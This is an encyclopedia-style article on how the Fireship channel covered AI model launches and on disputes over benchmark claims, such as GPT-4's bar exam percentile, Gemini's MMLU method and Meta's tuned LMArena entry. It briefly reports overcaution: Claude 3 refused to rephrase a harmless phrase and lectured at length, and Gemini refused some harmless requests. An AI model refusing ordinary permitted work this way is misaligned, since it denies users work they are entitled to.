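# Fireship's coverage of AI model launches and benchmark claims

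## The channel and how it turns a model launch into a video

Jeff Delaney, an American web developer, started Fireship, a YouTube channel about programming, on 7 April 2017. He wanted to be a pilot, became an accountant, and then taught himself to program, according to Wizdeo's *Meet Jeff Delaney* (2023), the announcement for an interview film. He first called the channel Angular Firebase, after two Google products for building web apps, and renamed it in 2019, according to PrometheusRoot's *Fireship (Jeff Delaney)*.

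Before 2023 the channel's videos were mostly tutorials. Delaney published beginners' guides to tools such as Docker and Node.js, sold longer courses on his own site, and from late 2019 ran a series called 100 Seconds, in which each episode introduced one language or tool. He told YesPress that he took "complex topics that would take 30 minutes to explain" and covered them in 100 seconds. His teaching already included jokes, as in the title of a 2022 introduction to Java, *Java for the Haters in 100 Seconds*.

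Fireship has a large audience for such a technical subject. vidIQ's *Fireship* (2025) put the channel at 3.96 million subscribers in August 2025, and CreatorDB's *Fireship* (2026) put it at 4.24 million on 25 July 2026. Electrify, which invests in YouTube channels and has had a stake in Fireship since 2024, lists the channel on its website as having 4.3 million subscribers and 760 million lifetime views.

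The Code Report is the channel's short news format. An episode opens with the date, usually runs four or five minutes, and mixes explanation with memes and sarcasm. The format is older than the AI boom. Video descriptions collected by the social-media tracker LunarCrush carry the Code Report tag in March 2022, on an episode about running Linux on an Apple laptop, and that August, on one about the release of the web framework Astro. So Delaney already had a routine for covering product launches when AI companies began launching products every few weeks. He would explain what was new, try it, and link to the maker's announcement.

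Most of the AI episodes are about language models. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it answer questions, write essays or produce code. Frontier models are the most capable ones at the time of their release. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and charge for access. Others release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, so that anyone can download and run it. A multimodal model works with images, sound or video as well as text. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test questions or tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and the channel constantly jokes about its arrival.

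### The GPT-4 episode of 15 March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Delaney's episode about it came out the next day, and the English-learning site VoiceTube (2023) has a transcript. He gives the date, names the programme, calls GPT-4 the "most savage generative text model" he has ever spoken to, and says he is shaking because he may have just become obsolete. Then he promises to tell viewers seven things they need to know.

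He first covers the model's name and who can use it. GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, and he jokes that the four stands for the four horsemen of the Apocalypse. Paying ChatGPT users had access immediately. Programmers had to join a waiting list for the API, which lets their own programs call the model. He names Microsoft's Bing Chat and the language app Duolingo as early customers.

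Delaney then supports the claim that GPT-4 is smarter with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's own account of the model. He says GPT-4 passed the bar exam in the top 10%, while its predecessor scored in the bottom 10%, and that it was acing Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take to earn college credit. He adds that it solved the easy programming puzzles on the site LeetCode but mostly failed the medium and hard ones, which reminded him of chess engines in the early 1990s. His LeetCode summary matches OpenAI's table, in which GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. But "acing" overstates the Advanced Placement results, since GPT-4 got the top mark of 5 on nine of the fifteen exams in the table and only a 2 on each of the two English exams.

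Delaney spends the most time on the third point, which is the one he tests himself. He says GPT-4 could take in about 25,000 words, up from about 3,000. For a programming teacher this was the threatening part, because a user could now paste in any tool's documentation and ask for a tutorial. He tried it on signals, a feature that Angular's makers had only just announced and that GPT-4 could not have known about because its training data ended in 2021. The first answer was wrong. He then copied the project's introductory file into his prompt and got what he calls a "near perfect tutorial", except that it included a step to install a made-up package named signals. He expected such errors to become rarer as developers wrote their documentation with AI in mind. He also gave GPT-4 five of his own functions to document and thought it did a pretty good job.

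This test is small, with one feature, one retry and no count of failures, and a viewer could repeat it in ten minutes. It is still more informative for a working programmer than the exam results, because it shows both that supplying the missing text makes the model useful and what mistake remains afterwards.

Delaney covers the remaining points more quickly. GPT-4 accepts images as well as text, so it can turn a rough sketch of a website into a working page or solve a maths problem from a photograph. It is noticeably slower than other models and likely to be expensive, since OpenAI bills by the token, a chunk of text that he equates roughly with a word. Sixth, he reports that GPT-4 readily wrote a poem about Donald Trump, which ChatGPT had refused to do, and that it is "82% more likely to deny a disallowed prompt". Last, developers can give the model a persona through a standing instruction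 called a system message; his example is a persona that believes the Earth is flat.

He closes with a mock farewell, saying it has been an honour to learn to code with his viewers but "the role of the programming teacher is now obsolete". He compares himself to a dial-up connection in a world of 5G towers, then jokes that viewers should buy his masterclass on AI prompting, available as soon as GPT-4 has finished writing it. Three weeks later, on 5 April, the channel did publish a video called *Masterclass: AI-driven Development for Programmers*.

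Some people who sell programming courses have since reported falling sales. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in July 2026, the course author Josh Comeau said a new course was on track to sell about a third as many copies as usual. Comeau thought AI was the biggest of several causes and had heard from other authors whose revenue had fallen by half or more. These are a few sellers' impressions and concern paid courses, whereas Fireship's free channel kept gaining subscribers.

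### The bar exam and the 82%

Delaney repeated the top-10% figure without questioning it. He told viewers that OpenAI's paper described the model's gains in detail, but the paper gives no source for this figure. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, checked the references in OpenAI's appendix and found nothing in them about the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test that many American states share.

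OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the exam, which splits its points evenly between multiple-choice questions and essays. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so anyone who wants to rank a score must use a chart from another source. On the February 2019 chart from Illinois, whose charts are the best known, a score of 300 falls at the 90th percentile, which would explain OpenAI's figure. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July, and on the latest available July chart GPT-4's score falls at roughly the 68th percentile.

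July candidates include repeaters, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's ranking among first-time candidates. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, twice the official first-timer average on the multiple-choice half. No one publishes the standard deviation, so he calculated it from New York's pass rate as σ = (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean and z is the standard normal value that matches the share of candidates who fail. He then removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 with people who qualify as lawyers.

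| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among first-time takers who passed, but its tables put it at the 45th. The lower figure fits the rest of the calculation. About 62% of first-time takers score below GPT-4 and 31% score below the passing mark of 270, so the share of those who pass but score below GPT-4 is (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 45%.

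The researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to *Stellar or so-so?*, a 2023 VnExpress news report. He doubted the way they had graded the essays, but when he repeated the multiple-choice half fifty times, he got 75.6% of answers right, almost identical to their 75.7%. The first-timer figures depend on his assumptions about the spread of scores. The July figure doesn't, and it is enough to show that "top 10%" is wrong as a description of how GPT-4 compares with ordinary candidates. The model still passed, and its improvement over GPT-3.5, which Martínez put at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers, is still enormous. Delaney could not have known any of this a day after the launch, though he could have noticed that the percentile came from the company selling the model. In later episodes he openly distrusted such numbers.

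Delaney misworded the 82% figure. On its product page, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 is "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than GPT-3.5, on its internal evaluations. Delaney turned that fall in answers into an 82% rise in refusals, which is a different quantity. Suppose GPT-3.5 wrongly answered 20 of every 100 forbidden requests. An 82% cut would leave 3.6, so refusals would rise from 80 to 96.4, an increase of about 20%. The two phrasings agree only if the older model answered exactly half of such requests. Delaney had the direction right, and his point that tricking the model would get harder stands, though OpenAI conceded in the technical report that users could still get around the safeguards.

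### Sponsors and owners

The transcript of the GPT-4 episode contains no advertisement apart from the imaginary masterclass. Later launch episodes often have a real advertisement. The description of *Meta's Llama 4 is mindblowing but did it cheat?* (8 April 2025) begins with a link to Augment, an AI coding assistant. *OpenAI's new slop machine is open for business* (1 October 2025), about the video generator Sora 2, promotes Blitzy, which sells AI code generation to large companies. Sentry, whose software tracks errors in other software, sponsored the July 2025 episode on xAI's Grok 4. Some launch episodes have no sponsor link, including the one from 23 October 2024 on Anthropic's Claude learning to operate a computer.

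Neither Augment nor Blitzy made the model under discussion, and those two titles give little sign that anyone softened the verdict. The conflict of interest is less direct. Both companies do better when programmers believe that AI can write their code, and a launch episode reaches many programmers while they are deciding whether to believe it. The sponsorships are weak evidence that money draws the channel towards AI. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, has sponsored episodes about a mobile app framework and a version of Linux. An AI coding tool called DevGPT was already sponsoring The Code Report in September 2023, before the channel had an outside investor.

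That investor is Electrify Video Partners, a London company that three media and finance executives founded in 2021. It raised $85 million from the private equity fund Capital D two years later, according to Tubefilter's *Electrify raises $85 million to invest in long-form YouTube content* (2023). Electrify says its partnership with Delaney began in 2024 and that it has been "strengthening the team" since, but it does not give the size of its stake. According to Electrify's *We scale creator businesses*, it usually buys a majority stake, leaves the founder in creative charge and has its own staff sell the sponsorships. They sold sponsorships for more than 500 videos across all its channels in 2025. Electrify is therefore probably Fireship's majority owner, though only the investment itself is certain.

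Who writes the episodes is also less clear than it was. Electrify Video Partners has advertised for a news editor who could write Fireship's news scripts with Delaney and "replicate the unique, quirky, and humorous tone" of the channel. In a second advertisement, *Freelance Scriptwriter/ Researcher, Fireship*, with a closing date in August 2024, the company asked for scripts that could easily be read as a voice-over. It has also looked for freelance editors to work with "creators and scriptwriters" (*Video Editor (Freelancer), Fireship*), which suggests that scriptwriters have become a normal part of the production. The episodes stayed in the first person throughout. The "I" who feared for his job in March 2023 was almost certainly Delaney writing about himself, but a hired writer may have drafted the lines from 2024 on.

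## Company demonstrations and what users received: Gemini, Sora and GPT-4o

Google announced Gemini, a multimodal model meant to overtake GPT-4, on 6 December 2023 and released a film of someone playing with it at a table. Two days later, Fireship's *The Gemini Lie* (2023) opened with its own fake demonstration. Delaney says he made some phone calls and got access to Gemini Ultra, the largest of the model's three sizes, which the public could not yet use. He asks it what it sees, and a voice identifies a nuclear warhead and cheerfully offers to help him build one in his garage. He then confesses that he never had access and "tricked you through the power of video", as he says advertisers and propagandists do every day.

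### How Google made the Gemini film

In Google's film a person draws a duck, shuffles three cups with a ball under one of them and makes hand gestures, while a voice comments almost at once. Google's staff gave Gemini still frames from the footage and typed their prompts, though most viewers would have concluded that it was watching live video and listening to the person speak. The staff also gave the model more help than the film shows. In one scene the voice announces, apparently unasked, that the person is playing rock, paper, scissors. The staff had actually asked what the person was doing and added the hint that it was a game. Google also cut the delays and shortened the answers, as Lovejoy and Goldberg wrote in their AI newsletter, in *Gemini... is all a lie?*.

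Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, first reported the discrepancy on 7 December, after Google confirmed to her that it had used still images and text prompts. Delaney does not mention her in his narration, but he adds a test using prompts that Google had published in a blog post. He gave GPT-4 the same rock-paper-scissors prompt, and it named the game. He then tried a harder prompt from the post, a photograph of hand signals that spelled out an encoded message. GPT-4 guessed that it was American Sign Language. Delaney doubted this, but he didn't know the answer and asked viewers to post it in the comments.

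He could not run either prompt on Gemini Ultra, so he had to rely on Google's claim that it could solve the harder puzzle. The easier puzzle is more useful because it shows that a product his viewers could already use, given the same picture and hint, could match a scene that looked like a breakthrough.

Delaney had been less careful the day before. In The Code Report (2023) of 7 December he called the demonstration "absolutely insane" and said that Gemini could follow a video feed and "respond in real time". He was especially impressed that it tracked the ball under the moving cups. He did ask whether this was all "a marketing sleight of hand", but he answered by looking at what people could use, not at how Google had made the film. After a few minutes with Gemini Pro, the mid-sized version already running in Google's chatbot Bard, he found it fast, much better than the Bard of six months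 earlier and not quite as good as GPT-4. He advised viewers to "prepare to be disappointed". *The Gemini Lie* corrects the real-time claim but doesn't mention that he had made it himself.

### Was it a lie?

Google defended the film. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, wrote on X that all the prompts and outputs in it were real and "shortened for brevity". He said the film illustrated what products built on Gemini could look like and that Google had made it to inspire developers. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, called it "completely real" on 11 December but also acknowledged that Google had shortened parts of it, according to Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. Delaney concedes that Google was "totally transparent" about the editing and credits it with "an entire blog post" on how the demonstrations worked.

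His title therefore goes further than his script. A lie requires an intention to deceive, and Google made little effort to hide the real prompts, which it published on the day of the launch. But Google's defence is incomplete. In its notice about shorter delays, it disclosed that Gemini was slower than it looked, but not that Gemini hadn't been responding to video or speech. It is also difficult to see how the prompts in the film can be "real" in the rock-paper-scissors scene, where the audience hears neither the question nor the hint.

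The best evidence that the film misled people is Delaney's own first episode. He had looked through Gemini's technical paper for the episode, yet he still told a large audience of programmers that the model responded to video in real time. It is fair to call the film "misleading", though "lie" is too harsh. Calling it "totally transparent" is too kind because few people who watch a launch film then read a developers' blog.

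A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss risks from AI, was also annoyed. They wrote under the post *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* that some members had not been sceptical enough of "a product announcement dressed up as a technical demo".

In December 2023, users received Gemini Pro in Bard, in English and in more than 170 countries and territories, according to Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*. Ultra reached paying subscribers in February 2024, without the fluent conversation over live video shown in the demonstration film. Four months after the film, Gizmodo's *Google’s Gemini Demo* judged its contents "still nowhere close to reality". That is right about the live conversation but slightly unfair about video, because Google had also unveiled Gemini 1.5 Pro in February. According to the newsletter article *Context Is Everything*, that model could answer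 questions about long recordings that users gave it. Google did eventually build the product that the film presented as already existing. It let developers stream live video to a Gemini model in December 2024, a year after the demonstration, and gave phone users with a subscription a live camera feature the following spring.

### Gemini's pictures of people

The next dispute was over a feature that people could use, the image generator that Google added to the Gemini app (formerly Bard) at the start of February 2024. GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race or history* describes how users who asked for historical scenes got Native Americans dressed as Vikings and Black, Asian and Middle Eastern people in Nazi soldiers' uniforms. Conservative politicians and newspapers took the pictures as proof of political bias at Google. On 22 February, about three weeks after the launch, Google stopped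 Gemini from generating any images of people (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) and described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may well want more than one kind of person, but the tuning made no exception for requests where a range is plainly wrong, such as soldiers of a particular army in a particular year. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

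Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* described how a system can produce the first fault by rewriting a user's prompt to ask for diversity. This rule works well for "a doctor" but badly for "a Viking", and testers would have noticed the problem after trying a few historical prompts. Google co-founder Sergey Brin admitted soon afterwards that the company had "definitely messed up" the testing, according to 404 Media's *‘Boob Shirt’ Speaks (Through an AI Model of Themselves)*. Google brought pictures of people back for paying users in late August, six months after pausing them.

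Delaney had joked about something similar before the feature existed. In his 7 December episode, he said that Google would hold Ultra back until it had finished its safety tests and the model "reaches 100% on the Hella woke benchmark", a pun on HellaSwag, a real test of common sense. He joked about a "woke" benchmark again in his March 2024 episode on Anthropic's Claude 3. The December joke was about the quality that Google would overdo, but it would be generous to call it a forecast, because Delaney was mocking Google for testing too much and Brin complained that it had tested too little.

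Delaney's description of Gemini in that December episode as an "anything-to-anything model" that could generate images on the fly held up less well. Raghavan explained that the February feature relied on Imagen 2, a separate image model, so the pictures that caused the trouble did not come from the ability Delaney had praised. By August 2025 Google had a Gemini model, nicknamed Nano Banana, that made and edited pictures itself. The channel covered it on 29 August in *Google's nano banana just killed Photoshop... let's run it*. The published description, collected by LunarCrush, contains the claim that image editing has "changed forever", followed by the question of how good the model is in the real world. By then, viewers could try the model themselves on the day they saw the video.

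### Sora

On 15 February 2024, a week before Google paused its image feature, OpenAI previewed Sora, which makes video from a written prompt or a still image. The best-known clip showed a woman in sunglasses walking down a city street at night. Sora could make videos up to a minute long, according to Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*, but only OpenAI's chosen testers and a group of artists could use it.

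OpenAI avoided Google's mistake. OpenAI's *Sora* (2024) carries a notice that Sora generated every video on the page "directly" and "without modification". It also lists weaknesses, such as that a person may bite into a cookie and leave no bite mark. OpenAI could still have selected the best clips, since it did not give the number of failed attempts behind each one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly addressed this doubt by posting videos made from prompts that people sent him on Twitter, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sora (text-to-video model)*, although he still chose which results to post.

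Three months later, Delaney was treating Sora as the standard for the field. In The Code Report (2024) of 15 May, he called Google's newly announced rival, Veo, "extremely impressive" compared with the previous year's systems but "one step behind OpenAI". The public could use neither product. He was ranking them by clips the companies had chosen, although five months earlier he had warned viewers never to trust anything that came out of "the magic glowy box".

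Paying ChatGPT users in the United States and Canada got Sora in December 2024, almost ten months after the preview. *The 'Wild West of the Internet' Returns* (2025), an article in Caltech's student newspaper, The California Tech, describes the output as fairly low quality, with silent clips of a few seconds, or up to 20 seconds on the most expensive subscription. The longest clip was thus a third of the length OpenAI had advertised. Delaney's ranking did not last either, because in May 2025 Google released a version of Veo that generated sound, four months before OpenAI had a model that could.

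OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a phone app for making and sharing short AI videos. Fireship's episode appeared the next day under the title *OpenAI's new slop machine is open for business*. ("Slop" is a common insult for cheap, mass-produced AI content.) In the title, Fireship criticises what people would do with Sora 2, but in the published description it praises how well the model works. It presents Sora 2 as more accurate, realistic and controllable than anything before it, and promises to consider whether people who make videos are "about to go the way of the dodo". The praise closely follows OpenAI's announcement, which the description links to and which introduced the model as "more physically accurate, realistic, and more controllable than prior systems".

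The channel also posted a clip it made with the Sora app, in which Altman screams "Eat your slop, piggies" at people kneeling before him. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* gave this as an example of critics condemning the app while making their own videos with it. The charge of inconsistency is true but not very damaging, because a reviewer has to try a product. The clip is also better evidence than anything Delaney could offer about the first Sora in February 2024, when he had no access. It shows that someone outside OpenAI could get a recognisable person, speech and a crowd into one scene within hours of the launch.

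People who got into the app mostly confirmed the title. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes Pikachu robbing a pharmacy and SpongeBob giving a speech as Hitler. Michigan Public's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, found a "highly addictive stream" of ten-second videos that were sometimes funny and sometimes strange. Many others could not get in because the app required an invitation, and people were soon selling codes on eBay. According to 404 Media, users complained after a week that they could hardly generate anything without getting an error message about a violation. The company had considerably changed what users received since Delaney's episode without releasing a new model.

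In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport doubted that the app would survive, and gave the expense of generating so much video as a main reason. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, about six months after the app's launch. Fireship was still publishing at that point, though its description had raised the possibility that video makers would go extinct.

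### GPT-4o and the wait for its voice

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Its demonstration was honest, and the problem was the delay. OpenAI's staff talked to the model live in front of an audience, interrupted it and asked it to change its tone. ChatGPT already had a voice mode, but it used three programs in sequence: one turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. Each step took time, and the language model had no access to the speaker's tone. GPT-4o handles everything in one model, as Willison explained on the day. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), it answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation, while the old voice mode took 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. *Hello GPT‑4o* also states that all its videos run "at 1x real time", an assurance that Google's Gemini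 film had lacked.

Delaney's episode two days later, *Another glorious battle for AI dominance... GPT-4o vs Google I/O*, covers OpenAI's launch alongside Google's annual developer conference. He found the "human-like conversational abilities" the most impressive part, mocked the default voice as a Californian accent "set to maximum cringe", and predicted a huge leap forward for AI girlfriends. He then told viewers that they could use the model that day but not the conversational part, and called this disappointing. He preferred OpenAI's demonstration to Google's Project Astra, an assistant that answered questions about what a phone camera saw, because Astra replied more slowly and sounded more robotic. Once again he was judging two products he could not try, but he described GPT-4o accurately.

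OpenAI had promised the new voice mode "in the coming weeks". It arrived in stages:

| What OpenAI showed in May 2024 | When users received it |
|---|---|
| Text answers, with text and images as input | 13 May 2024 |
| Live voice, for a small group of paying users | 30 July 2024 |
| Live voice, for paying users generally | from 24 September 2024 |
| Live conversation about what the camera sees | from 12 December 2024 |
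| Pictures generated by GPT-4o itself | from 25 March 2025 |

The first small group waited eleven weeks for the new voice mode, and most subscribers waited nineteen or more. Neither group received the voice from the demonstration, whose accent Delaney had joked about. OpenAI withdrew that voice within a week of the launch, after many listeners compared it to Scarlett Johansson's. The actress had turned down a request to voice ChatGPT, and she objected publicly.

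Of GPT-4o's features, image generation took longest to reach users. OpenAI's announcement included examples of images the model had made, and Willison noticed them immediately. Delaney described a model that combined text, vision and audio, but his episode focused on the voice and did not mention the images. When the image generator came out ten months later, Fireship covered it in a video, which the channel links in the description of *OpenAI launches "genius" o4 model with a programming CLI tool* (2025).

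## Benchmark scores and the tests he ran himself: Gemini, Claude, Llama and Grok

In Fireship's *The Gemini Lie*, Delaney criticized both the edited film and Google's benchmark claims. Google advertised Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and a chart on its website showed Gemini at 90.0% and GPT-4 at 86.4%. Delaney called this "a bit dubious" because Google had tested the two models in different ways, and he checked the technical report to find out how.

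### How Gemini reached 90%

GPT-4's 86.4% is a 5-shot score, meaning the model saw five solved examples and then answered the question directly. Gemini's 90.04% comes from a method Google calls CoT@32. CoT stands for chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Delaney wrongly described CoT@32 as "up to 32 intermediate reasoning steps". As Google explains in its report, *Gemini* (2023), the model works through the same question 32 separate times, and Google accepts an answer if enough of those attempts agree on it. Otherwise, Google uses the answer the model gives without any written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement for each model by checking what worked best on a separate set of questions.

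Google also put GPT-4 through this procedure, so its report allows a fair comparison.

| MMLU method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot (GPT-4's score as OpenAI published it) | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One direct answer, both models run by Google | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority vote of 32 attempts | 85.0% | about 87% |
| Majority vote, or the direct answer if too few agree (CoT@32) | 90.04% | 87.29% |

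Delaney gave viewers the two most important like-for-like results. With CoT@32, GPT-4's score rose to 87.29%, but Gemini still led. With five examples, Gemini's score fell to 83.7%, which he called "well below GPT-4". He was right that Google's chart exaggerated Gemini's lead. His "well below" claim has weaker support, because it relies on OpenAI's own score for GPT-4, and the two models practically tied when Google ran both with one direct answer.

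The table also shows how much the last step of the method contributed to Gemini's record. An ordinary vote among 32 attempts added one point to its score, and falling back on the direct answer when the attempts disagreed added five more. The rule is legitimate, since it can only help if disagreement really does indicate that the written reasoning has gone wrong. But the benchmark's creators put human experts at 89.8%, so Gemini passed them by about a quarter of a point, or some 34 of the 14,042 questions, and would have fallen short with any of the other methods.

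A chatbot normally gives its users one answer, without a vote among 32. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an outside evaluation from the same month, left the voting out of its MMLU test because generating so many answers costs too much for many uses. The rows that Google left off its chart were more useful to a programmer choosing between the two products.

Delaney then told his viewers never to trust benchmarks, "especially benchmarks that don't come from a neutral third party". He said the only true way to evaluate AI is "to vibe with it", meaning to use it and see. He added that Google's own paper called the benchmarks "mid at best", or mediocre.

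Delaney's dismissal of the benchmarks went further than Google's own report, which Google has revised since the episode. In it, Google warns that test material in a model's training data may distort the scores. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, Google reported 87.8% for Gemini Ultra and 95.3% for GPT-4. After Google trained Ultra for another hundred steps on web pages that matched HellaSwag's practice questions, its score rose to 96.0%, although Google gave the model one example in that test and ten in the test where it scored 87.8%. Google called for better tests with no leaked data, but it also wrote that the existing ones give "an indication of the model capabilities".

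### Claude 3 and the Svelte library

Three months later he had a chance to apply the rule. Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 in three sizes called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and The Code Report (2024) covered it the next day. Delaney said that Opus, the largest, was beating GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra "on every major benchmark", but then mentioned a maths test on which Gemini Ultra was still ahead. The coding scores especially impressed him, including those of Haiku, the smallest model. All the comparisons came from Anthropic, and he did not remind viewers that it was not a neutral party.

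The omission mattered because Anthropic had compared Claude with an old GPT-4. Most of the GPT-4 scores in its table were those OpenAI had published when it launched the model a year earlier, such as 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. Delaney mentioned neither the version nor the footnote. He also joked that Gemini was "hella bad" at HellaSwag, citing the score that Google had shown to depend heavily on a model's training data.

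He followed the other half of his rule much better. For his imaginary "woke" benchmark, he asked Claude for a poem about Donald Trump. It wrote one and added two paragraphs on what was wrong with the poem, then did the same for Barack Obama, so he judged it fairly balanced. It refused to give him tips on overthrowing the government. It also refused to rephrase "apex alpha male" and lectured him for four paragraphs on how such language could hurt other men. GPT-4 and Gemini both did as he asked. Viewers could learn from this that Claude 3 was irritatingly cautious with harmless requests, which the table of scores did not show.

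Delaney said the most important test for him was whether the model could write code. He asked for code that used an obscure library he had written for Svelte, a framework for building web pages. Claude's answer was nearly perfect on the first attempt, which no other model had managed. GPT-4 ignored the library and produced "total nonsense", while Gemini did somewhat better but mixed in code from React, a rival framework. He then gave Claude about ten prompts, some with images, while working on an app in Next.js, a React-based framework. He said he could paste the code straight into his project every time. He concluded that Claude was "likely the best coding AI out there right now".

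The Svelte test was useful because Delaney knew the library well enough to spot a mistake immediately, and Anthropic had no reason to prepare its model for it. But the test doesn't separate programming skill from memory. In his Angular test a year earlier, pasting in the documentation had been enough to fix a similar failure. GPT-4 may have failed on the Svelte library only because it had never seen the documentation, and he doesn't mention supplying it this time. The Next.js session is weaker evidence for "best", since he doesn't mention giving those ten prompts to any other model.

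Nine months later, in The Code Report's *Sam Altmans new 200 ChatGPT has a big Elon problem* (7 December 2024), Delaney tried o1 pro mode, the main attraction of OpenAI's new $200-a-month subscription. The o1 model generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and pro mode gives it more computing power. Delaney said that this would "apparently" improve its benchmark scores, a more careful word than any he had used about Anthropic's table. He again reported a result with Svelte, saying that the model "almost correctly" built an app in Svelte 5, the framework's latest version. It also drew a decent unicorn as a vector graphic. He called it quite impressive, but said he wouldn't be buying it for his kids. He did not explain what was wrong with the app, so viewers couldn't tell how much work it would take to fix.

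By then, his Claude coverage was moving from models to what programmers could do with them. The October 2024 episode, *Claude has taken control of my computer*, covered an upgraded Claude Sonnet and a feature that let it operate a computer. The description of Fireship's April 2025 episode on OpenAI's o4-mini listed a comparison of coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, but no benchmarks. This suited the subject, because a coding tool's usefulness depends on how well it finds files, runs programs and recovers from errors, which multiple-choice exams don't test.

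### Llama 4 and the model nobody could download

Open-weight models should be the easiest to judge by Delaney's rule, because anyone can run them. In a December 2023 episode, he showed viewers how to run Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. According to the description collected by LunarCrush, he also set out to see whether it was a good alternative to GPT-4.

Meta's Llama 4, released on 5 April 2025, was harder to try. The two models Meta published, Scout and Maverick, had 109 billion and 400 billion parameters. Neither would run on a consumer graphics card, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *llama does not look good 4 anything*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Most people therefore had to rely on scores, and the most impressive came from LMArena, a public leaderboard then also known as Chatbot Arena.

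Visitors to LMArena type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, because the expected share is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in rating. Maverick entered in second place with a rating of 1417, as Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

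But that rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned to produce answers people would like, not to the model it had released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests for people to inspect, and promised to rate the public version and change its rules. The public Maverick ranked around 32nd. That was just ahead of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, according to FastML's *llama 4 smells bad*.

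Fireship released the episode *Meta's Llama 4 is mindblowing but did it cheat?* on 8 April, in the middle of the row. In the description, he promises a "first look" at the models and a discussion of an unrelated memo from the head of Shopify, but doesn't answer the question in the title.

Some critics suspected Meta of training Llama 4 on the benchmark questions themselves. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at the company, denied this and blamed the uneven results on outside services that had not yet set the models up properly. However, Meta did take second place on LMArena with a model that nobody could download. Its announcement had called the entry "experimental", but that is a weak defence, much like Google's blog post about the Gemini film. A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said quite openly on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version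 of Llama 4 Maverick that would come near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He concluded that many benchmarks are easy to game, but did not dwell on the fact that Meta had just gamed one.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, went further in a Financial Times interview in January 2026. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying "results were fudged a little bit", and adds in its own words that the team used different models for different benchmarks. The second charge is more serious because it would extend the problem beyond one leaderboard. But LeCun was leaving on bad terms and had said he'd had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

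The independent evidence is mixed. Many outside testers could not match Meta's results, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*. Mowshowitz reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had confirmed the scores, but only on the benchmarks Meta chose. Even when a neutral party checks the scores, a company can choose to publish only the tests on which its model does well. "Cheat" is a fair word for what happened on LMArena, but nobody has proved that Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions.

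### Grok 4 and the "trust me bro" benchmarks

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Fireship published *Grok 4 pushes humanity closer to AGI… but there's a problem* (2025) two days later. In the video's description, he mocks Musk for having the "trust me bro" benchmarks to prove that Grok 4 was the world's most powerful model. He then asks how well it compares in real life, and lists another Svelte 5 test among the topics.

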